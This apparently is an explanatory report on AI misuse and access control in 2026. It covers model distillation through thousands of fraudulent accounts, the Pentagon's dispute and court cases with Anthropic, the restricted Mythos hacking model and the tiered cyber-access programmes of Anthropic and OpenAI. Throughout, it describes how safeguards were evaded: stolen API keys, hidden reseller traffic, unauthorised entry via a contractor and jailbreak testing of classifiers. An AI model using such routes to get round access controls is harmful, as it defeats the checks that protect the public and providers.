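Anthropic also found that Moonshot had forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its Kimi model's. Almost 300,000 requests reached Claude this way in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, who Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, had asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic bans such tracking and doesn't serve China, but this user had no way of knowing that either rule applied.

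Because lawsuits are unlikely to help much, providers rely on technical countermeasures. Anthropic runs classifiers trained to recognise extraction, and Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes saved conversations less useful for training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also set up a way to coordinate their response, according to the Fudan essay.

### What the ban counts leave out

Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans covers more than hacking. For hacking alone, Anthropic closely studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study included only cases with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so the full number of bans for hacking is probably higher. OpenAI counts operations instead of accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since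 February 2024, including scams and covert influence campaigns.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operations from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company says it chose as the most notable and novel. A Russian-linked group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also highlights an operation, partly run by two Chinese undergraduates, that found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These cases show what some attackers did with Claude, but not how common such attackers are.

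All of these figures count only misuse that somebody noticed. If bans rise next year, there may be more attackers or Anthropic may have become better at finding them, and the count alone won't show which. Some misuse is especially hard to detect. Criminals connected to the ShinyHunters extortion group used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks, during which their requests would have looked like the owner's. Anthropic also found a reseller hiding its customers' requests by using a service that keeps no record of what users ask.

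Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models and credits their safeguards. Zhipu's retreat from Fable gives this claim some support. But here too, Anthropic can report only the hacking it detects, and Mythos had far fewer users.

A ban does not always end the activity. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that was giving virus researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers seldom stay on one platform and may use several AI models at different stages of an operation, so an operation that OpenAI counts as disrupted may be continuing on another company's model.

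## The Pentagon dispute: when the government rejects a supplier's terms

Most customers of an AI company accept its usage policy as written. The US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, is large enough to bargain. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic remove its last limits on military use, and when the company refused, the government tried to cut it off from all federal work.

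American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits over the dispute, the usage policy for the Pentagon's work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, so the dispute was not about hacking. It still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding.

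Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit after delivery. The department and its contractors ran the model on their own systems, where Anthropic could not see their requests or switch the model off. This made the department more like a buyer of Cobalt Strike than a customer of a hosted model. The arrangement caused no recorded trouble at first. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

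### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new department platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

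On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts to buy AI services. This extended the demand Anthropic was resisting to every AI developer that wanted the department's business.

The department's main argument was that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that elected officials, who answer for choices within those limits, should make them. A supplier that added its own limits would, in Hegseth's words, hold "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is what they offered, a commander's objection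 would be understandable. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The "any lawful use" standard is weak here because a use may be lawful only because no legislature has considered it. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that the department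 makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Both sides agreed that Anthropic could decline to sell and that the department could buy elsewhere. They disagreed about whether a supplier could sell while keeping its conditions, and about what the government could do to a supplier that insisted on them.

A military operation made the dispute worse. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) uses media reports in the court record to identify it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors. Michael took this as a sign that the company might interfere. The record doesn't show what concerned the executive. Nobody disputes that Amodei later told the department Anthropic had no objection.

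On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not contest, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise the department would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the act would imply that the department could not do without it.

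Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### The supply chain risk designation

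A government that buys a network router has to trust everyone who helped make it, because a manufacturer could install a hidden feature that lets a foreign intelligence service read the traffic. Two American statutes let officials exclude a supplier because of this kind of risk. On March 3 Hegseth used both against Anthropic.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
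| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What officials can exclude | The supplier's products from the department's national security systems | The supplier from an agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for that agency's work |
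| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Court set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | Court upheld the designation on September 25, 2026 |

Both statutes require the official to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

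Besides ending Anthropic's own contracts, the designation restricted other contractors. On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. The ban clearly covers an aircraft manufacturer whose engineers use Claude to write software for a military jet. The same manufacturer may also have an accounting program that runs on Claude and handles the jet's invoices along with all its others. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says it is unclear whether the ban covers back-office tools like this, and predicts that some contractors will stop using Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

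Customers reacted within weeks, according to the court record. More than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

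Using this power against an American company over its published terms departed from the power's traditional use. Congress drafted the older statute out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code entering through a global supply chain. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes the 2018 act as another tool traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers. Anthropic had not hidden its restrictions, which were in a contract that the department had worked under since 2025.

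### The California case

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. It filed the California case on March 9. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on the merits of nearly every claim.

The judge in the Northern District of California based her ruling first on the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Hegseth and Trump had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and ideology in their announcements. Michael wrote in his risk memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the danger had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The judge concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

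Lin also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing, by acting without telling Anthropic what it was accused of. This mattered because the accusation rested on a mistake. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model once the department had installed it. The government dropped the point and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes, although the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

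The designation also failed under § 3252 itself. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, which does not describe a company that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", which Lin took as a sign that the stated reasons were not the real ones.

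The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic lost on one point, its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also left the department free to stop buying Claude and use another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit case

But Anthropic lost the Washington case. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation during the lawsuit. The judges did agree to move quickly because Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

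The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority thought Anthropic's good intentions made no difference because the statute concerned what a supplier does to a product, not why. Katsas agreed that Lin could reasonably have found no hostile motive, but wrote that only the older statute, which refers to an "adversary", required one.

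Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only deceptive or subversive acts of the same kind. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces lawful terms in good faith must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

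The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract through training. Training does give a developer that power, and it is the one control that still works after the model has left the developer's systems. But the evidence that Anthropic had used it against the government was thin. The judges cited occasions when Claude refused government users' requests. The incident that the government's lawyers stressed in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court relied on.

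The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same chronology. The D.C. Circuit majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that the department kept giving Anthropic work during the years it campaigned for AI safety, and acted only when negotiations over the clause broke down. The majority therefore attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal. Lin attributed it to the publicity, because the disputed limits had also been in place for years without complaint and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

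Neither chronology shows whether the government was reacting to the refusal or to the publicity, because Amodei's final refusal was itself a public statement and no comparable company refused in private. Lin's argument is stronger for the measures that only she reviewed. The president's order covered agencies with no role in defence, and Hegseth's boycott covered private business unconnected to the military, so both are hard to explain as responses to doubts about a weapons system. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed was narrower and closer to an ordinary purchasing decision.

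The majority also accepted that the department could act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. It thought that ending the contract in the ordinary way, giving the same reasons, would have hurt the company's reputation just as much. It also noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad significance,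 according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the § 4713 designation remains in force.

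### The clause after the rulings

Neither lawsuit challenged the "any lawful use" clause itself. Lin left the department free to choose its suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit treated the clause as a term the department could consider essential. Both rulings therefore left in place Hegseth's instruction to put the clause in every AI contract. That instruction changes the rules AI companies can set for their largest public customer, and Congress never voted on the change.

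OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The memorandum had required the clause for seven weeks, which suggests that OpenAI accepted it. The two parties also described a "safety layer" in the agreement. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked internal message, but OpenAI had just gained the business Anthropic was losing. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, so opinion inside the rival companies was less uniform than their contracts might suggest.

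Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of two kinds of work, but the department could still do that work with another company's model. If Hegseth was right that no other vendor had objected, the refusal may have little practical effect on surveillance or autonomous weapons. A limit like this protects the public only if most capable suppliers insist on it.

It also lasts only while the supplier can afford to lose the buyer. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year on average. By its own estimate, the full set of government measures would have cost it billions in 2026, at least twenty times as much. The California ruling removed the broadest measure, so the actual cost is probably much lower, and a company valued at $900 billion could bear it. A start-up that earned most of its income from defence contractors probably could not bear such a loss and would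 have to accept the clause or close.

The government's position was weaker than the designation implied, because it wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which had exceptional hacking ability. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The government still issued an export-control order against Anthropic in June.

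The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could affect suppliers that have no dispute with the military. National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, and so could "deny" the government a service. The industry association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calls the decision troubling because it creates uncertainty for contractors. The same reasoning would seem to cover a model trained to refuse to write exploits, if an agency wanted exploits and the developer would not provide a version without the refusals. Neither court had to decide that question, because Anthropic had already allowed the department to use its models for offensive cyber operations.

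## Project Glasswing: a company chooses who gets its strongest model

On April 7, 2026, during its court fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company had discussed the model with US officials, but it decided itself who could use it.

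### The April launch

Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human direction. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of a machine. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement.

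Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. The project had twelve launch partners: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access so they could scan their own code and open-source projects.

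Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so reading ten million tokens of code once would cost $250. Members could use the model through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were also members of the project. Because members reached the model through these services, they never had a copy that could leak as Cobalt Strike did.

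The announcement set no threshold for joining. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but the announcement gave other organisations no way to apply. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes the project as limited to "a few major technology companies", which undercounts the members but fits most of the names Anthropic announced. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the ideal home for such work, but in October it was still running the project itself.

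### Uninvited users

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had used Mythos Preview without an invitation since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an outside contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was by combining this person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor.

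The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. Contrast Security's security chief, David Lindner, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but the only evidence he offered was how easy this breach had been.

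The intruders came through a supplier, so choosing the members more carefully would not have stopped them. Hosting the model had not yet helped Anthropic stop them either, as they were still using it when Bloomberg published its report two weeks after the launch.

### The June expansion

On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave a criterion for the first time, that a successful attack on each new member's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included more suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet security requirements before it got access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program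 to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

Under this criterion, a company whose software keeps patient records at thousands of hospitals could qualify, but one of those hospitals probably could not. This is reasonable because a flaw that the software company fixes is fixed for every hospital that installs the update. But no software company will check the computers that a hospital's own staff set up, perhaps badly, or the code that a contractor wrote for it years ago.

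The criterion therefore favours large organisations, even if nobody intends it to. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI companies "help decide which defenders can use the most advanced cyber capabilities". Lindner worried that smaller companies would struggle most to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The project, with about 200 members, reached at most one in a thousand of them.

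### One model, two products

A week later Anthropic released a stronger model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with most of its hacking ability blocked. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and at first only members of Project Glasswing could use it.

The model from April was Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 later replaced it as an upgrade that Anthropic called comparable or somewhat stronger, and it costs $10 and $50 per million tokens instead of $25 and $125. News reports often call both models "Mythos", but test results from April and May are for Mythos Preview.

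Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. If a user asks for an exploit, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead under its own safeguards, and the user is notified of the switch. Anthropic said these switches happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers also caught harmless requests. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress.

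Those tests didn't include attempts to get round the classifiers. Anthropic offered outside testers money for flaws they found. They spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on almost any request, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them first. It also began to keep all requests to these models for 30 days, including those sent through cloud companies.

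On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. A week later, on June 9, it called its safeguards robust enough. The likely explanation is that it lowered a different requirement. In its June 2 statement, it had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it gave up precision in Fable 5's classifiers. This is a reasonable trade for most customers, who never ask about hacking, but a poor one for defenders outside Project Glasswing.

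Later that month a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take both models offline temporarily. In August Anthropic opened a new route for defenders, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Companies on its Enterprise plan could run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never gives the model instructions directly, so cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic also planned to put Mythos 5 inside other companies' security products in the same way, and offered $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software.

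This reaches many more defenders, and Anthropic doesn't have to judge each person's intentions. It still has to trust that customers are scanning their own code.

### Three tiers and an application form

Since the spring, Anthropic had also run the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved security professionals. On October 6 it divided the programme into three tiers and added the Mythos models to all of them. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

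| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Companies that test clients' security, and organisations' own red teams | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids or aircraft operating systems |
| What it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
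| Evidence | Identity or business check and a description of the work | Also proof of skill or standing, such as an accreditation or certified testers | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All tiers forbid extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and a few other activities. A firm that wants to use its access on clients' systems needs separate approval for each service it offers, and the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

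The published rules address much of the complaint about secret criteria. A researcher who works alone and earns her living from bug bounties can get Defense Access with a passport and a description of her work. But if she wants help building exploits, she needs Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference. She can't meet these conditions alone, however skilled she is.

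Applicants must also secure their own accounts, for instance by replacing API keys at least every seven days. Criminals connected to ShinyHunters had access through a stolen key for three weeks, which this rule would have cut short.

A refused applicant can keep using the public models and may reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic doesn't offer an appeal to anyone outside the company, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Its grounds for refusal include straightforward ones, such as an identity it can't confirm, and others that leave it wide discretion, such as an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Yet it reviews every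 application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so an applicant from another country depends partly on American officials.

Members of Project Glasswing moved into Specialized Access without a new review for current models. Newcomers must show that they test critical systems and need more than Red Team Access allows. Anthropic says that operating critical infrastructure is not enough, but the June expansion selected members for the importance of their code. A water company's supplier that joined in June may therefore have access that Anthropic would refuse to an identical supplier today.

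### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The early results came from the members and Anthropic. On May 22, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic chose these examples, and the members had little reason to publicise disappointing ones.

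Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and here it published enough for outsiders to check some of its work. In May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for flaws of every severity, including flaws that other Claude models had found:

| Stage | Number of findings |
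|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already found the May figures strange. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic released so few details that people had to take its word for it.

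Some of the delay is ordinary, because developers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and many of these reports were recent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted about 2,500 reports around the start of September, so about half of November's total went out in the next two months. But volunteers maintain much open-source software, and several told Anthropic in May that they were overloaded, with some asking it to slow down.

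Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found other problems in Anthropic's public list. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the listed flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's summary gave 421 fixes but its detailed list only 202, and Garrity could not explain the gap. The outside firms' 94% confirmation rate is evidence that the model doesn't invent flaws, but the confirmed bugs include some that were already known and some that maintainers will probably never fix.

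Anthropic also had thousands of confirmed flaws that it hadn't yet reported, because it couldn't write and send the reports fast enough. Anyone who stole the list of these flaws would have a supply of zero-days.

Repairs went much faster where the organisation that found a flaw also owned the code. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws found in its code, and business customers used a public Claude model to fix more than 2,100 in their own code within three weeks. This is the best argument for giving software vendors access first, since they don't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. It also suggests that Anthropic's funding for open-source maintainers may do more good than further scans of their code.

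### How far ahead was the model?

Independent tests supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it in a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated company had no security staff and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would be able to take over a well-defended network.

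OpenAI seemed to catch up almost at once. AISI found that its GPT-5.5 model finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May. GPT-5.5 also solved 71.4% of expert puzzles against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. (The figure for Mythos Preview differs from the 73% in AISI's first report.)

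AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, but the members of Project Glasswing had a later one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version, which finished the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in the same round. It also finished a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that no model had completed before.

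In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, two skills that Anthropic had presented together. To measure exploit building, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (with a range of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The uncertainty is large, but the lead in exploits is clear enough.

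The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may not be due to a better model, because these organisations had also started to spend far more on looking for flaws, partly with Anthropic's credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

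The hardest test of Mythos Preview was curl, a program for transferring data that is among the most heavily checked software in the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Schneier went further and wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The curl result supports him for code that people have already searched thoroughly, but most code hasn't been, and nobody has published a comparison on an equal budget.

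Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may be fewer false alarms, since a model that can build a working exploit can check its own findings. Fewer false alarms matter when people have to read every report. Epoch AI also says Mythos Preview judges severity better than earlier models. Garrity didn't compare models, so his figures don't contradict this, but they show that maintainers still can't rely on Claude's ratings.

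Other critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which was selling a competing model, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". By May 20, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some people in the security industry found the alarm overblown. No disaster had followed, but that is weak evidence because almost nobody could use the model. The wider public release of GPT-5.5 is better evidence, and it caused no catastrophe either. But GPT-5.5 was weaker at building exploits, so its release can't show what an unrestricted Mythos Preview would have done.

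The head start was short. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview had scored 29.2%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 76.3% for the newest Mythos model and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. The two companies' scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which company leads, but OpenAI's model appears to be well ahead of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in models anyone can download had made the question of access irrelevant. That same month, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

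## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: verification by tier

Unlike Anthropic, which chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, OpenAI lets people and organisations apply for access, and it loosens a model's safeguards according to what they can prove about themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI was already preparing such a programme in December 2025, after its models' success rate on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

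Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot on February 5, 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents it as a way to reduce the obstacles that safeguards create for defenders. Individuals could get looser safeguards by proving their identity. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), this involves submitting a photo of a government identity document, which the company Persona processes. Teams that needed more could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

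On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added more tiers and a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by "clear, objective criteria". The company considered it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. But at first OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

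Three more cyber models followed in 2026.

| Model | Announced | Compared with the ordinary model | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 14 | Refuses less, and can analyse compiled programs without their source code | Vetted vendors, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 7 | Refuses less, with about the same skill | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 10 | Refuses much less, and builds some kinds of exploit better | Approved customers in the top tier |
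| GPT-6 Cyber | November 5 | More skilled at most hacking tasks | Selected customers in the top tier |

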